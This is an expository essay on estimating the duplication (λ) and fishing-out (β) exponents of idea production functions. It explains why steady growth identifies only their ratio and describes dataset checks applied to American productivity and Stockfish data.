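# Telling Fishing-Out from Duplication in Idea Production Functions

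## The two parameters and the equation that contains them

An idea production function is an equation that relates research effort to the growth of technology. Growth economists use it to explain why living standards rise over the long run, and researchers have since applied it to single fields such as computer chips, crop yields and software. Its usual form has two exponents. The first, λ, governs the effect of having more people do research at the same time, and the second, β, governs how a field's accumulated discoveries affect further research.

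A forecaster needs both parameters to predict how progress in a field would change if research effort doubled tomorrow and stayed twice as high as it would otherwise have been. The size of the immediate jump in the rate of progress depends on λ. How quickly the jump fades depends on β and on how fast the field was already moving.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, a survey of ways to estimate such functions, write the equation as

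growth rate of A = θ × I^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of technology. For a whole economy it is usually total factor productivity, the output the economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. For software it can be efficiency. For the chess engine Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues measure how much less computation later versions need to play as well as earlier ones. I is research input, which may be a count of researchers or research spending divided by a wage, which converts dollars into a number of people. The constant θ absorbs the units, so counting researchers in thousands instead of singly changes θ but not λ or β.

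The left-hand side is a percentage rate, which matters for interpreting β. A rise from 100 to 110 and a rise from 1,000 to 1,100 both count as 10 per cent, although the second adds ten times as much.

### What λ measures

Doubling the number of researchers in a field multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. If A was growing at 10 per cent a year, its growth rate rises to 20 per cent with λ = 1, rises to about 14 per cent with λ = 0.5, and stays at 10 per cent with λ = 0. λ is approximately the percentage increase in the growth rate when the number of researchers rises by 1 per cent.

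The usual reason for expecting λ below 1 is duplication. When two laboratories pursue the same result and both find it, the field gains one discovery from two projects. Patent races encourage this because each firm wants to be first. Larger teams also spend more of their time on coordination, such as holding meetings and checking that the parts of their work fit together. And some research has to happen in order. If the design of a second experiment depends on the outcome of the first, a second team cannot usefully start on it until that outcome is known.

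Talent is another candidate for inclusion in λ. If the ablest people already work in a field, the next thousand recruits will on average be less productive. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) point out in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that whether this effect belongs in λ depends on how one measures effort. They divide research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers. Less able researchers earn less, so hiring them adds less to measured effort, and the measure already adjusts for falling talent. A head count makes no such adjustment, so two economists who agree on what happened in an industry could still arrive at different values of λ.

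The value of λ may also depend on how fast research expands. Bloom and colleagues observe that duplication and a shortage of talent would be problems if a country tried to double its research within a year, but that both might be milder if the increase were gradual. This makes it harder to forecast the effect of a sudden doubling, because the available data probably come from decades of gradual growth. λ could also be above 1 in theory. Bloom and colleagues cite work by Michael Kremer that allows for this because researchers may benefit from one another's company (network effects), and they report no consensus on the right value.

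### What β measures, and its relation to φ

If the number of researchers stays fixed, each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(−β). With β = 0, a field growing at 10 per cent a year keeps growing at that rate for ever. With β = 1, its growth rate falls to 5 per cent after the first doubling, and the first three doublings take ten, twenty and forty years.

Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, explains such a decline by comparing research to fishing in a pond. If the pond holds only 100 fish, each catch makes the next fish harder to find, and researchers may likewise make the most obvious discoveries first. But old ideas also help new research, which Jones calls the "standing on shoulders" effect. A chemist today has instruments, theories and published results that a chemist a century ago lacked. This effect and fishing out work in opposite directions, and a single exponent represents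 their net effect.

Jones writes that exponent as φ, and he puts the amount of new technology on the left-hand side where Erdil and colleagues put the growth rate:

new A per year = θ × I^λ × A^φ

Dividing both sides by A gives the earlier equation, with β = 1 − φ. In Jones's notation, fishing out outweighs the help from old ideas when φ is negative, which means that each researcher adds less to A, in absolute terms, than a predecessor did. The growth rate falls under a much weaker condition, that φ is below 1. When φ is between 0 and 1, researchers become more productive in absolute terms, but not fast enough to keep up with the rising level of A. So β can be positive, and exponential growth can get harder, even in a field where old ideas help more than the loss of easy ones hurts. Calling β the "fishing-out parameter" is convenient shorthand for the net result of both effects.

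Two estimates from Bloom and colleagues, both assuming λ = 1, show how widely β can vary. For the density of transistors on computer chips, they report a β of 0.2, hence a φ of 0.8. When density doubles, each researcher adds about 1.7 times as many transistors as before, but the growth rate at constant effort falls by 13 per cent. For the American economy as a whole, they report a β of 3.4. If productivity doubled, each researcher would add less than a fifth as much as before, and the growth rate at constant effort would fall by about nine tenths. Bloom and colleagues concede that their title is a little loose and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be more accurate.

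Their chip figures also show why β differs from the rate of decline in research productivity, which is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. In semiconductors, research productivity fell by 6.8 per cent a year between 1971 and 2014, faster than the roughly 5 per cent for the whole economy. But chip density was growing at 35 per cent a year, and economy-wide productivity at about 1.5 per cent, so the fall in semiconductors was slight relative to growth.

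Some of that contrast comes from how A is measured. If an analyst replaced A with its square, every growth rate would double, β would halve, and λ would stay the same. Comparisons of β between a field measured in transistors and a field measured in economic output are therefore less informative than they look. Erdil and colleagues propose defining A as the version of the measure that eventually grows exponentially when research input does. This rule excludes some bad choices, such as the logarithm of a quantity that is itself growing exponentially, but it doesn't determine whether to use A or its square, because both satisfy it.

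### From Romer to Jones

The first models of this family to become standard had no fishing out. Erdil and colleagues note that Paul Romer's 1990 model corresponds to λ = 1 and β = 0. In this model, the growth rate is proportional to the number of researchers, so a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth forever. A government that permanently raises the share of its people who do research permanently raises growth.

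Jones (1998) explains in *Growth* that, under Romer's equation, if population grows exponentially and a constant share of people do research, the growth rate of income per person also grows exponentially. This did not happen in the twentieth century. Bloom and colleagues estimate that American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, which in Romer's equation implies that productivity should grow 23 times as fast. Actual productivity growth was somewhat slower at the end of the period than at the start.

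Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, had made this objection and proposed a modified Romer model to meet it. The modified equation allows λ to differ from 1 and β to differ from 0. When β is above 0, constant research effort produces slower and slower growth as A rises, so effort must keep rising to keep growth constant. Long-run growth then depends on the growth of research effort, rather than on its amount as in Romer's model. Since the share of people in research cannot rise for ever, long-run growth ultimately depends on population growth. Raising that share still makes a country richer, because growth rises temporarily and technology stays at a permanently higher level after growth returns to its old rate.

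Some economists defended β = 0 by supposing that the variety of products grows in exact proportion to population. The number of researchers per product then stays constant, and so does growth, even though total research effort rises and no product's equation includes fishing out. On this view, β cannot be inferred from aggregate figures. Jones replied that the result depends on the exact proportion, because growth accelerates again if variety grows more slowly than population. Data on single products gave a more direct answer. Bloom and colleagues found that research effort on chip density rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while density kept doubling about every two years. An increase in the number of products cannot explain this fall in research productivity within a single product. The team found similar declines for most crops they examined, although one of their two measures for cotton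 moved the other way. A positive β is the better-supported assumption, but its size remains an open question.

### Steady growth, the ratio r and identification

Steady growth, which economists also call a balanced growth path, is a state in which A and I each grow at a constant rate. In the equation this is possible only if the drag from rising A exactly cancels the push from rising I, so that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of technology. Rearranged, this gives the ratio that Bloom and colleagues, in the account of Erdil and colleagues, call the returns to research effort:

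r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I

If effort grows at 4 per cent a year and technology at 2 per cent, r is 0.5. The ratio has no finite value in Romer's case, where β is zero and growing effort never produces steady growth.

Steady growth is an idealisation, and real economies can spend a long time away from it. In the abstract of a 2022 review, listed in *Research Papers by Charles I. Jones*, Jones argues that American growth has exceeded its long-run rate for more than fifty years because education levels and the share of effort going to research were rising and misallocation of resources was declining, none of which can continue indefinitely.

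The value of r is enough to determine the long-run growth rate that any steady growth of effort will support, the growth of effort that a given rate of progress requires, and the eventual gain from the forecaster's doubling, which leaves A 2^r times as high as it would have been. But r does not determine how quickly that gain arrives. For example, suppose effort and technology are growing at 10 per cent a year in two fields, both with r = 1. In one field λ and β are both 1, and in the other both are 0.5. Effort then doubles overnight in each field and goes on growing at 10 per cent a year from its new level. Solving the equation gives the following paths, where "gain" is A relative to its course without the doubling.

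| Years after the doubling | Growth rate, λ = β = 1 | Gain, λ = β = 1 | Growth rate, λ = β = 0.5 | Gain, λ = β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 1.00 | 14.1% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 14.4% | 1.39 | 13.0% | 1.19 |
| 10 | 12.3% | 1.63 | 12.2% | 1.35 |
| 20 | 10.7% | 1.86 | 11.2% | 1.59 |
| Long run | 10.0% | 2.00 | 10.0% | 2.00 |

The two fields had exactly the same history before the doubling, but after five years the extra progress is 39 per cent in one and 19 per cent in the other. Someone planning for the next five years therefore has to take the difference between the fields into account, though someone planning for the next century could ignore it.

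Economists call this an identification problem. Data of a given kind identify a parameter if an ideal and unlimited supply of them would determine its value. The definition excludes problems that more data can fix, such as short series and noisy measurement. If the data do not identify a parameter, estimating it requires data of a different kind, not just more observations.

Erdil and colleagues note that the idea production function has three unknowns, θ, λ and β, so estimating it requires the growth of A and the path of I over at least three periods, or at least four data points if the equation includes a simple noise term. Counting equations this way helps only if the equations differ. Under steady growth they do not, so even three hundred periods would yield only r.

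## Why steady growth reveals only the ratio

Taking logarithms of the idea production function shows why even three hundred periods of steady growth would yield only r. With g for the growth rate of A, the equation becomes a sum:

log g = log θ + λ log I − β log A

An economist with annual figures for A and I could run a linear regression of log g on log I and log A, whose coefficients would estimate λ and −β. But a regression separates two coefficients by comparing years in which one variable was high relative to the other, and there are no such years under steady growth.

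### Two series on one line

Suppose A grows at a constant rate g and I at a constant rate g_I. Both rates are continuous, so growth of 24 per cent multiplies A by e^0.24, or about 1.27, in a year. Log A and log I then rise linearly over time, and plotting log A against log I gives a straight line with slope g/g_I. As explanatory variables, the two logs are therefore perfectly collinear, meaning that each is an exact linear function of the other.

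Writing the starting values as A₀ and I₀ and substituting both growth paths into the log equation gives

log g = (log θ + λ log I₀ − β log A₀) + (λ g_I − β g) × t

The left-hand side is constant, so the bracket multiplied by time, t, must be zero. This requires λ/β = g/g_I, which is r, and places no other restriction on the two exponents. The other bracket must equal log g, but θ is unknown and can be adjusted to fit any λ and β, so if one pair of exponents fits, a pair half the size also fits exactly at every date.

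Suppose effort in some field grows at 20 per cent a year and technology at 24 per cent, so that r is 1.2. One economist believes that λ is 0.9 and β is 0.75, while another believes that they are 0.3 and 0.25. If both set A and I to 1 in the starting year, both need θ = 0.24. Five years later, effort has risen 2.7-fold and technology 3.3-fold. With the larger exponents, the extra effort has multiplied the growth rate by 2.46 and the higher level of technology has divided it by 2.46. With the smaller exponents, both factors are 1.35. Both economists therefore predict 24 per cent growth every year, so data from steady growth cannot show which of them is right.

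The smallest pair that fits is λ = β = 0, again with θ = 0.24. Erdil and colleagues identify this case with models of exogenous growth, in which the rate of technological progress doesn't depend on what researchers do. Steady growth is therefore not evidence that research has any effect, and inferring r from it assumes that λ is above zero.

Switching to Jones's notation does not help, even though its left-hand variable, the amount of new technology per year, rises over time instead of staying flat. That amount is g times A, so if g is constant it is just a rescaled copy of A. A regression on log I and log A would fit perfectly with φ = 1 and λ = 0, and equally well with any other pair for which λ = r(1 − φ). This bears on *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity* (Abdih and Joutz 2006), which estimated a long-run knowledge production function from time series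 and concluded that old knowledge strongly helps produce new knowledge. Only periods when the growth rate drifted can separate φ from λ in series like these.

The problem arises even when growth cannot be sustained. In *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, Jones (2002) calls any constant growth a "constant growth path" and reserves "balanced growth path" for constant growth that could continue for ever. By his figures, the number of researchers in five leading economies rose by 4.8 per cent a year between 1950 and 1993. About 3.6 points of this came from a rise in the share of workers doing research, a rise that must eventually stop. While it lasts, log A and log I stay on their line just as they would if population growth had supplied all the new researchers.

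### How growth adjusts when effort changes

Separating λ from β requires a period in which A and I leave the line. Differentiating the log equation with respect to time shows what happens then:

(dg/dt)/g = λ g_I − β g

The growth rate rises when the push from growing effort, λ g_I, exceeds the drag from rising technology, β g, and falls when the drag is larger. If g_I stays constant, the growth rate settles where the two are equal, at g = r g_I.

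The speed of settling follows from rewriting the equation in terms of 1/g, which is the number of years A would need to multiply by e (about 2.7) at its current growth rate:

d(1/g)/dt = β − λ g_I × (1/g)

This equation implies that the gap between 1/g and its long-run value decays exponentially at the rate λ g_I, so it halves every 0.693/(λ g_I) years. The long-run growth rate depends on the exponents only through r, while the speed of approach depends on λ. Tripling both exponents therefore leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged but makes the gap shrink three times as fast.

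Now suppose effort in the example doubles overnight and then keeps growing at 20 per cent a year from its new level. A is the accumulated result of past research and cannot jump, so at first only I changes, and the growth rate of A rises by a factor of 2^λ. The observer can calculate λ from the size of that jump.

The later path comes from an exact solution that Erdil and colleagues give for the idea production function. Over any interval, the increase in A^β equals βθ times the integral of I^λ. Applied to the doubling, this gives

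(gain in A)^β = 2^λ − (2^λ − 1) × e^(−λ g_I t)

The gain is again A relative to its course without the doubling, and it approaches 2^r as the exponential term fades.

| | λ = 0.9, β = 0.75 | λ = 0.3, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the doubling | 24% | 24% |
| Growth immediately afterwards | 45% | 30% |
| Growth after 5 years | 30% | 28% |
| Growth after 10 years | 26% | 27% |
| Time for the gap in 1/g to halve | 3.9 years | 11.6 years |
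| Gain in A after 5 years | 1.74 | 1.26 |
| Gain in A after 10 years | 2.07 | 1.49 |
| Gain in A after 20 years | 2.26 | 1.82 |
| Gain in A in the long run | 2.30 | 2.30 |

The economists' predictions differ by 15 percentage points on the first day and by about one point ten years later. By then the smaller exponents give the higher prediction, because a field with smaller exponents still has more of its eventual gain to come. Someone who began collecting data a decade after the doubling would have missed most of the evidence about λ.

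If effort stops growing, g_I is zero and only the drag remains, so the growth rate halves after 1/(β g) years. Starting from 24 per cent, that takes 5.6 years if β is 0.75 and 16.7 years if β is 0.25. We can therefore find β directly from the halving time, and λ then follows from r.

The half-lives in the table apply exactly to 1/g. They are accurate for the growth rate itself only near its long-run value, because the drag is disproportionately strong when growth is far above that value. In the example, the first halving of the gap in g takes 2.4 years with the larger exponents and 9.9 with the smaller ones. The discrepancy can be much greater. Jones asked what would happen to American productivity growth, then averaging 1.46 per cent a year, if the share of workers in research stopped rising and the number of researchers grew only as fast as the population, at 1 per cent a year. With r at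 0.20, long-run growth would be 0.2 per cent, about a seventh of the starting rate. The long-run approximation gives half-lives of 69, 139 and 277 years for λ of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The exact figures are 13, 26 and 51 years, and they too double each time λ is halved.

This could matter within a working lifetime. By his figures, fifty years after the share of researchers stopped rising, productivity would be 32 per cent below its old trend if λ is 1 and 17 per cent below it if λ is 0.25, although r is the same in both cases.

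### What long time series can show

Growth economists rarely get to observe an overnight doubling of effort. They have several decades of annual figures in which research and technology both trend upward, and many of them analyse such figures through cointegration. Two series are cointegrated if each one drifts without returning to a fixed level, while some weighted difference between them does keep returning to one. The idea production function suggests which weighted difference to look for:

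log g = log θ + λ × (log I − (1/r) log A)

If the growth rate fluctuates around a stable level and λ is above zero, the expression in brackets must also fluctuate around a stable level, however far I and A rise. Estimating this long-run relation gives r but not λ. An error-correction equation then measures how strongly growth responds when the bracket is above or below its usual value. In Jones's version, the response coefficient is λ times the average growth rate, so dividing the coefficient by that rate gives λ.

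The ratio is the more trustworthy of the two estimates because it comes from trends, which over forty years outweigh most of the problems that usually distort a regression. Jones points out that business cycles, temporary measurement errors and a wrong guess about the lag between research and results have little effect on it. Regressing research on productivity for 1950 to 1993, he estimated r at 0.32, with a standard error of 0.02.

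Estimates of λ lack this protection because they depend on movements around the trend. When Jones estimated λ freely in the error-correction equation, he got 4.5, with a standard error of 2.4. Taken literally, this means that doubling the number of researchers would make technology grow more than twenty times as fast. He attributes the result to business cycles. A boom raises measured productivity and also makes it easier for firms to pay for research, so the two rise together even if the research has not yet produced anything. He then imposed values of λ between 0.25 and 1 instead of estimating it.

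Bottazzi and Peri (2005), in *The International Dynamics of R&D and Innovation*, carried out both steps using more varied data on patents and research employment in fifteen rich countries from 1973 to 1999. In their long-run relation, the coefficient on a country's research employment is λ/(1 − φ), which is r. They estimated it at 0.79 when they allowed only for permanent differences between countries, and at about 0.30 when they also gave each country its own time trend. So trends do not always give a firm estimate of the ratio either, because the estimate depends on how much of the upward movement the economist attributes to research.

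Bottazzi and Peri's error-correction step gave a coefficient of −0.070. Taken by itself, this means that a country's stock of knowledge closes about 7 per cent of any gap from its long-run relation each year, a half-life of roughly ten years. In the simple idea production function, dividing this speed by the growth rate would give β, and multiplying β by r would give λ. That calculation would be unreliable here because they assume that old patents lose a tenth of their value each year and include foreign knowledge as a separate input, and both choices affect how fast the stock adjusts.

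They also find that a rise in American research has its largest effect on innovation after five to ten years, whereas in the idea production function the growth rate jumps at once. Part of the delay arises because new knowledge attracts further research spending in their model, so the measured response combines the productivity of research with a later increase in its amount. Delays between research and its results cause a similar difficulty. If a new laboratory needs four years to produce anything, an economist who looks only at the first year will conclude that λ is close to zero.

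Researchers disagree about whether the long-run relation exists. Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, report that the cointegration implied by a positive β does not appear in the data. They argue that American productivity growth had shown no lasting decline since the early 1950s, even though the growth rate of research input had fallen to about a third of its earlier value. Long-run growth in the equation is r g_I, so productivity growth should have been falling toward a third of its earlier value as well.

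A low λ would weaken this objection, because adjustment would be slow. Suppose the growth of effort fell from 6 to 2 per cent a year in a single step. Fifty years later, technology growth would be 56 per cent lower with λ at 1 but only 31 per cent lower with λ at 0.25. A fall of nearly a third is still large, so slow adjustment can explain its absence only if λ is very low or the growth of effort declined much more gradually. Ha and Howitt's evidence therefore counts against both high and low values of λ, but more strongly against high ones.

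*Reinterpreting the Jones critique*, a study of the post-war American economy that allows for slow adjustment, finds broad support for idea-based growth theory. But it also finds too little information in the time series to determine the parameter values that distinguish one version of the theory from another.

### The minimum data

Without noise, the minimum of three growth rates is enough to find θ, λ and β only if the three points (log I, log A) do not lie on a line. Subtracting the log equation at one date from the equations at the other two removes θ and leaves two equations for λ and β. If the points lie on a line, as they do under steady growth, one of these equations is a multiple of the other, so they cannot determine λ and β separately.

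The moments just before and just after the overnight doubling, together with a date five years later, form a good triangle. Suppose the growth rates at these three points are 24, 44.8 and 29.6 per cent. Between the first two, I doubled and A stayed the same, so λ is log(44.8/24)/log 2, or 0.9. Over the whole period, log I rose by 1.69, log A by 1.75 and log g by 0.21. The rise in I alone would have raised log g by 0.9 × 1.69, which is about 1.31 more than it actually rose. The rise in A accounts for the difference, so β is 1.31/1.75, or 0.75.

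Real data give growth over an interval rather than at an instant. Erdil and colleagues show that the exact solution still gives one equation for each interval, as long as the economist knows how effort changed throughout the interval and not only its values at the ends. Three intervals require four measurements of A.

Noise adds at least one more unknown, because the economist must also estimate the size of the random fluctuations. With three intervals, some combination of θ, λ and β will typically fit the data exactly, leaving nothing from which to estimate the noise. Even the simplest kind of noise, with constant variance, therefore requires a fourth interval. More complicated kinds, such as noise that grows with the amount of research or produces occasional large jumps, have more parameters and require more intervals.

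These are minimums for getting any answer, and a useful answer usually takes far more data. Suppose effort in the running example rises 5 per cent above its trend instead of doubling. Growth would go from 24 per cent to 25.1 per cent with λ at 0.9, or to 24.4 per cent with λ at 0.3. If random events move annual growth by two points in a typical year, this 0.7-point difference can't be detected in any single year. Averaging over about thirty such years would reveal it, but the effect of the extra effort fades long before then. The 15-point difference after a doubling would be obvious straight away. How far A and I move off their line relative to the noise matters most, and extra decades close to the line add little.

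### When even the ratio is wrong

Dividing the growth of technology by the growth of effort gives r only if growth has settled. If the growth rate is falling by a proportion δ each year, the adjustment equation becomes −δ = λ g_I − β g, and solving it for the ratio gives

r = g / (g_I + δ/λ)

The simple division leaves out δ/λ, so it overstates r when growth is slowing and understates it when growth is speeding up (negative δ). For a given δ, the error is larger when λ is small. Similarly, Erdil and colleagues find by a different method that if effort rises continuously, dividing average growth rates gets closer to the correct answer as λ becomes large, even when neither series grows exponentially.

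A low λ also makes growth take longer to settle. Suppose effort in the example had grown at 40 per cent a year for a long time and then slowed to 20 per cent. Technology growth would start at 48 per cent and decline towards 24. An economist who divided technology's average growth rate over the next ten years by effort's would estimate r at 1.60 with the larger exponents and 1.94 with the smaller ones, when the true value is 1.2 in both cases. Data from the second decade alone would give 1.25 and 1.52. If effort growth had instead risen from 10 to 20 per cent, the estimates over the first ten years would be 0.84 and 0.69. The economist would wrongly conclude, for both fields, that a 1 per cent rise in effort eventually raises technology by less than 1 per cent.

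This affects the American figures too, because productivity growth slowed between 1950 and 1993. Jones estimated r at 0.32 from the trends alone, but when he accounted for the slowdown in the error-correction equation, the estimate fell to 0.178 with λ set at 1, 0.123 with λ at 0.5 and 0.076 with λ at 0.25. The formula above gives roughly the same three numbers if the growth rate fell by about 3.4 per cent of its value each year. With a lower λ, the same measured slowdown implies a larger departure from steady growth, and so a lower r. An economist who doubts that the slowdown was real, perhaps because official statistics missed some of the later progress, would favour an estimate closer to 0.32.

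Fast-growing fields can have the same problem. Rapid growth in effort shortens the adjustment, but a short record may still not cover it. For Stockfish, Erdil and colleagues got an r of 2.4 by dividing the growth rates, about three times the 0.825 they got by fitting the full equation. The fitted λ of about 0.4 implies that the adjustment has a half-life of nearly eight years, and the record covers only about a decade.

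## Testing whether a dataset can separate them

Statistical software will return estimates of λ and β for almost any two series, even when they contain hardly any information about the two exponents separately, so an economist should check the dataset before relying on them. Erdil and colleagues supply most of the necessary checks, and their two main case studies, American productivity and the chess engine Stockfish, give very different results.

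### The checks, in order

The place to start is the correlation ρ between log A and log I. If ρ equals 1, the two series lie exactly on the line that steady growth produces, and no method will separate the exponents. If ρ is a little lower, separation is possible but expensive. In a linear regression with n observations, the variance of each estimated exponent is

noise variance ÷ (n × variance of the explanatory variable × (1 − ρ²))

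Correlation therefore widens the standard errors as much as cutting the sample from n to n(1 − ρ²) observations would. This effective sample size is the second thing to calculate.

| Correlation of log A and log I | Share of the data that remains | Years needed to match 30 uncorrelated years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 40 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 160 |
| 0.95 | 10% | 310 |
| 0.974 | 5% | 580 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 1,500 |

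The formula is a rule of thumb and is probably optimistic for economic data. It assumes that the noise in one year is unrelated to the noise in the next, but a recession can depress productivity for several years. It also leaves out the spread of the data. At the same ρ, a field whose effort rose a hundredfold provides more information than one whose effort only doubled.

The third step is to fit both exponents at once. A regression of log g on log I and log A works if A rises in every period. If A stays constant or falls in any period, the logarithm of its growth rate is undefined, and the economist needs maximum likelihood instead. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that make the observed series most probable, and it requires an explicit model of the noise.

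The economist next plots λ against β, either by drawing the likelihood for every pair of values or by using a bootstrap. The bootstrap generates many variants of the dataset, refits the model to each and plots the resulting pairs. A compact, round cloud means the data constrain both exponents, while a long, thin ridge along the line λ = rβ means they constrain mainly the ratio.

The fifth check is whether the model does better than one with λ fixed at zero, in which research has no effect. If it doesn't, the dataset contains no clear evidence that this measure of research influences this measure of technology.

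Finally, the economist can choose values of λ and β, simulate A from the actual effort series with realistic noise, and check whether the fitting method recovers the chosen values. If simulations with λ = 1 and λ = 0.3 produce overlapping estimates, the economist cannot tell those values apart from an estimate on the real data. Comparing graphs of simulated and actual progress is a much weaker check, because when growth is nearly steady, any λ and β with the right ratio produce a realistic graph.

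### American productivity

Erdil and colleagues applied their methods to Bloom and colleagues' annual figures for American total factor productivity and research input from 1948 to 2014. The correlation between the two series is about 0.974, which reduces the effective sample size from 67 observations to 3.4, too few to estimate three unknowns and a noise term.

A rough calculation shows how little independent variation in effort remains. Effort grew by 5.15 per cent a year, but its correlation with productivity was 0.974, so it typically lay only about 20 per cent above or below the line fitted between the two. From the average growth rate of 1.41 per cent, 20 per cent more effort would raise growth to 1.69 per cent if λ is 1 and to 1.54 per cent if λ is 0.5. The economist would have to detect this difference of 0.15 percentage points in a series that fell outright between 1976 and 1983.

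That fall ruled out the logarithmic regression, so Erdil and colleagues used maximum likelihood. The table gives their results for productivity and Stockfish, with standard errors in brackets.

| | American productivity | Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 (2.51) | 0.476 (0.066) |
| λ | 1.33 (0.82) | 0.392 (0.079) |
| r from the fitted model | 0.25 (0.056, if λ is above 0) | 0.825 (0.15) |
| r from dividing growth rates | 0.27 | 2.4 |
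| p-value for λ = 0 | 0.13 | 0.004 |

In the productivity column, λ ranges from about −0.3 to 3.0 within two standard errors of the estimate, which covers every value anyone has seriously proposed. The standard error is 62 per cent of the estimate for λ and 46 per cent for β, but only 22 per cent for r. The ratio r can be this much more precise than λ and β only if their errors move together, so that a bootstrap run with a high λ also has a high β, as it would along a ridge. If effort and productivity had been uncorrelated over the same 67 years, the standard error of λ would have been roughly 0.19, small enough to distinguish a λ of 1 from one of 0.5.

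A recovery test would give poor results too. If estimates from artificial data scatter around the true value with the same standard error of 0.82, data generated with λ at 0.3 would yield a higher estimate than data generated with λ at 1 in more than a quarter of paired trials.

The figure of 0.056 for r excludes bootstrap runs in which λ came out negative. With those runs included, Erdil and colleagues got a standard error of 17.4, about seventy times the estimate, and they point out that the theoretical standard error is infinite. This happens because r is λ divided by β, and the estimates of both roughly follow bell curves that extend past zero. When both are near zero, small differences between their errors can change r greatly. For example, an otherwise unremarkable run with λ at −0.1 and β at 0.01 gives an r of −10. One run in a hundred with an r near 174 would be enough to produce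 a standard error of 17.4. More bootstrap runs would not help, because they would eventually include a still more extreme value. The median and percentiles of r, and the plot of λ against β, describe such a distribution better than the standard error does.

Excluding negative values of λ is reasonable, since few people believe that additional researchers slow progress, but it assumes part of the answer. Erdil and colleagues found λ below zero in 6 of their 100 runs, and their formal test of λ = 0 gave a p-value of 0.13. If research had no effect, chance alone would improve the fit by at least this much about 13 per cent of the time. The observed productivity series is only about three times as probable under the best-fitting λ as under a λ of zero. Erdil and colleagues conclude that the data give only weak evidence that measured research drives productivity, and that anyone who believes it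 does must have other reasons.

With a standard error of 0.82, the test would reject λ = 0 only about 25% of the time even if λ were 1. The series therefore provides little evidence that research has an effect and no evidence that it has none. Someone who already accepts that λ is well above zero can still use the estimate of r, which is about a quarter.

### The measure of research effort

A bad measure of effort could produce the same weak result. Bloom and colleagues used graduates' wages to convert spending into a number of researchers. Erdil and colleagues object that graduates in 1949 were very different from graduates in 2015, and that spending on intellectual property may not be the right input for economy-wide productivity.

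Temporary errors in measuring effort matter little for r, as explained earlier, but they can badly distort λ. An error of 20 per cent in a typical year would match American effort's typical distance from its trend line, so about half of the measured variation around that line would be error. A regression would then put λ at about half its true value.

Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, had already criticised the original estimates. Erdil and colleagues summarise the criticism as saying that the findings do not hold under reasonable changes to the measure of research input, especially for computer chips. The essay explains that the results depend so much on this measure because Bloom and colleagues treat progress in chips as a steady 35 per cent a year. When output is assumed to be constant, the calculated fall in research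 productivity comes entirely from the rise in the number of researchers. In medicine, life expectancy had risen by a roughly steady number of years instead of a steady percentage, and Bloom and colleagues measured output in years of life saved, which again makes it roughly constant.

Guzey and colleagues add that if each idea contributed a fixed number of transistors instead of a fixed percentage, research productivity in chips would have risen about 64,000-fold instead of falling 18-fold. This objection applies more to the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper, which they had already called loose, than to estimates of β, which describe percentage growth. The criticism of the input measure is more serious because redefining A cannot correct for counting the wrong researchers.

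Deciding which researchers to count is hard even in a small field. For chess software, an economist could count the people who work on the leading engines or everyone in the world who works on game-playing programs. The narrower group may well have grown much faster because it started from almost nothing, and if its growth rate is twice as high, dividing growth rates gives an r half as large. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure improves significantly on λ = 0, in which case an economist can't choose a measure by how well it explains progress.

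### Stockfish

The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess program, publish unusually detailed records. Erdil and colleagues had 255 measurements of its playing strength in Elo points, the standard chess rating scale. They converted these into efficiency using a published relation between Elo and computing speed, in which a gain of about 99 points equals a doubling of efficiency. They measured research input as the number of tests completed each day on Fishtest, the project's shared platform for testing changes to the program.

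Input and efficiency are much less correlated here than for American productivity, so the fit is better. The standard errors of λ, β and r are 20, 14 and 18 per cent of the estimates. The ratio r is no longer much more precise than λ and β, so the dataset contains separate information about each exponent. In a recovery test with standard errors of this size, estimates from data generated with λ at 0.3 would almost never overlap with those from data generated with λ at 1.

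The test also rejects λ = 0, with a p-value of 0.004. The observed series is about sixty times as probable under the best-fitting λ as under zero. Erdil and colleagues then fitted the model to the first 80 per cent of the data, once with λ free and once with λ fixed at zero, and scored both versions' predictions on the rest. The later data were about 16 times as probable under the free-λ version as under the other, which they describe as only a slight advantage.

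In 2020 Stockfish's efficiency jumped when its developers introduced a small neural network to evaluate positions. Erdil and colleagues therefore used a noise model that allows rare, large gains, and chose the 80 per cent cut-off so that the jump fell within the data used for fitting. With an earlier cut-off, the comparison would have depended on which version happened to allow for bigger surprises and would have revealed little about λ.

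The slow adjustment described earlier accounts for much of the gap between the two values of r. Tests grew by 23 per cent a year, which with the fitted exponents would eventually sustain efficiency growth of only 19 per cent, but actual growth averaged 55 per cent. With a half-life of nearly eight years, growth could have stayed well above its long-run level for most of the eleven-year record. Suppose that efficiency was growing at a continuous rate of 100 per cent a year (a factor of 2.7 every twelve months) when the record began. With the fitted exponents, growth would have fallen to 27 per cent by the eleventh year and averaged 44 per cent over the record. Dividing growth rates would then give an r of 1.9, even though the true value is 0.825.

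Growth would have had to start at nearly 190 per cent to average 55 per cent through slow adjustment alone. The 2020 jump could explain some of the remainder. A single jump that doubled efficiency would add at most 6 points to average growth over eleven years, and so at most 0.27 to the crude ratio. This decomposition takes the fitted λ as given, so it shows that the two estimates are compatible but doesn't independently confirm the lower one.

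A more basic problem is that the rate of progress may affect how many tests people run. The estimate of λ is too high if they run more tests when the program is improving quickly and good ideas are plentiful, and too low if they run more when progress has stalled. Economists usually solve such problems with an instrument, a variable that affects progress only through its effect on research input. Erdil and colleagues could not find a suitable one, and they accept that this problem, or a different specification of the model, could overturn their result.

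### How the noise model affects the estimates

Maximum likelihood requires an assumption about how luck enters research, and this assumption can determine λ. In one of Erdil and colleagues' noise models, each unit of research effort has its own independent luck. In another, all research at a given moment shares the same luck. Both models give the same average path of progress but different fluctuations around it.

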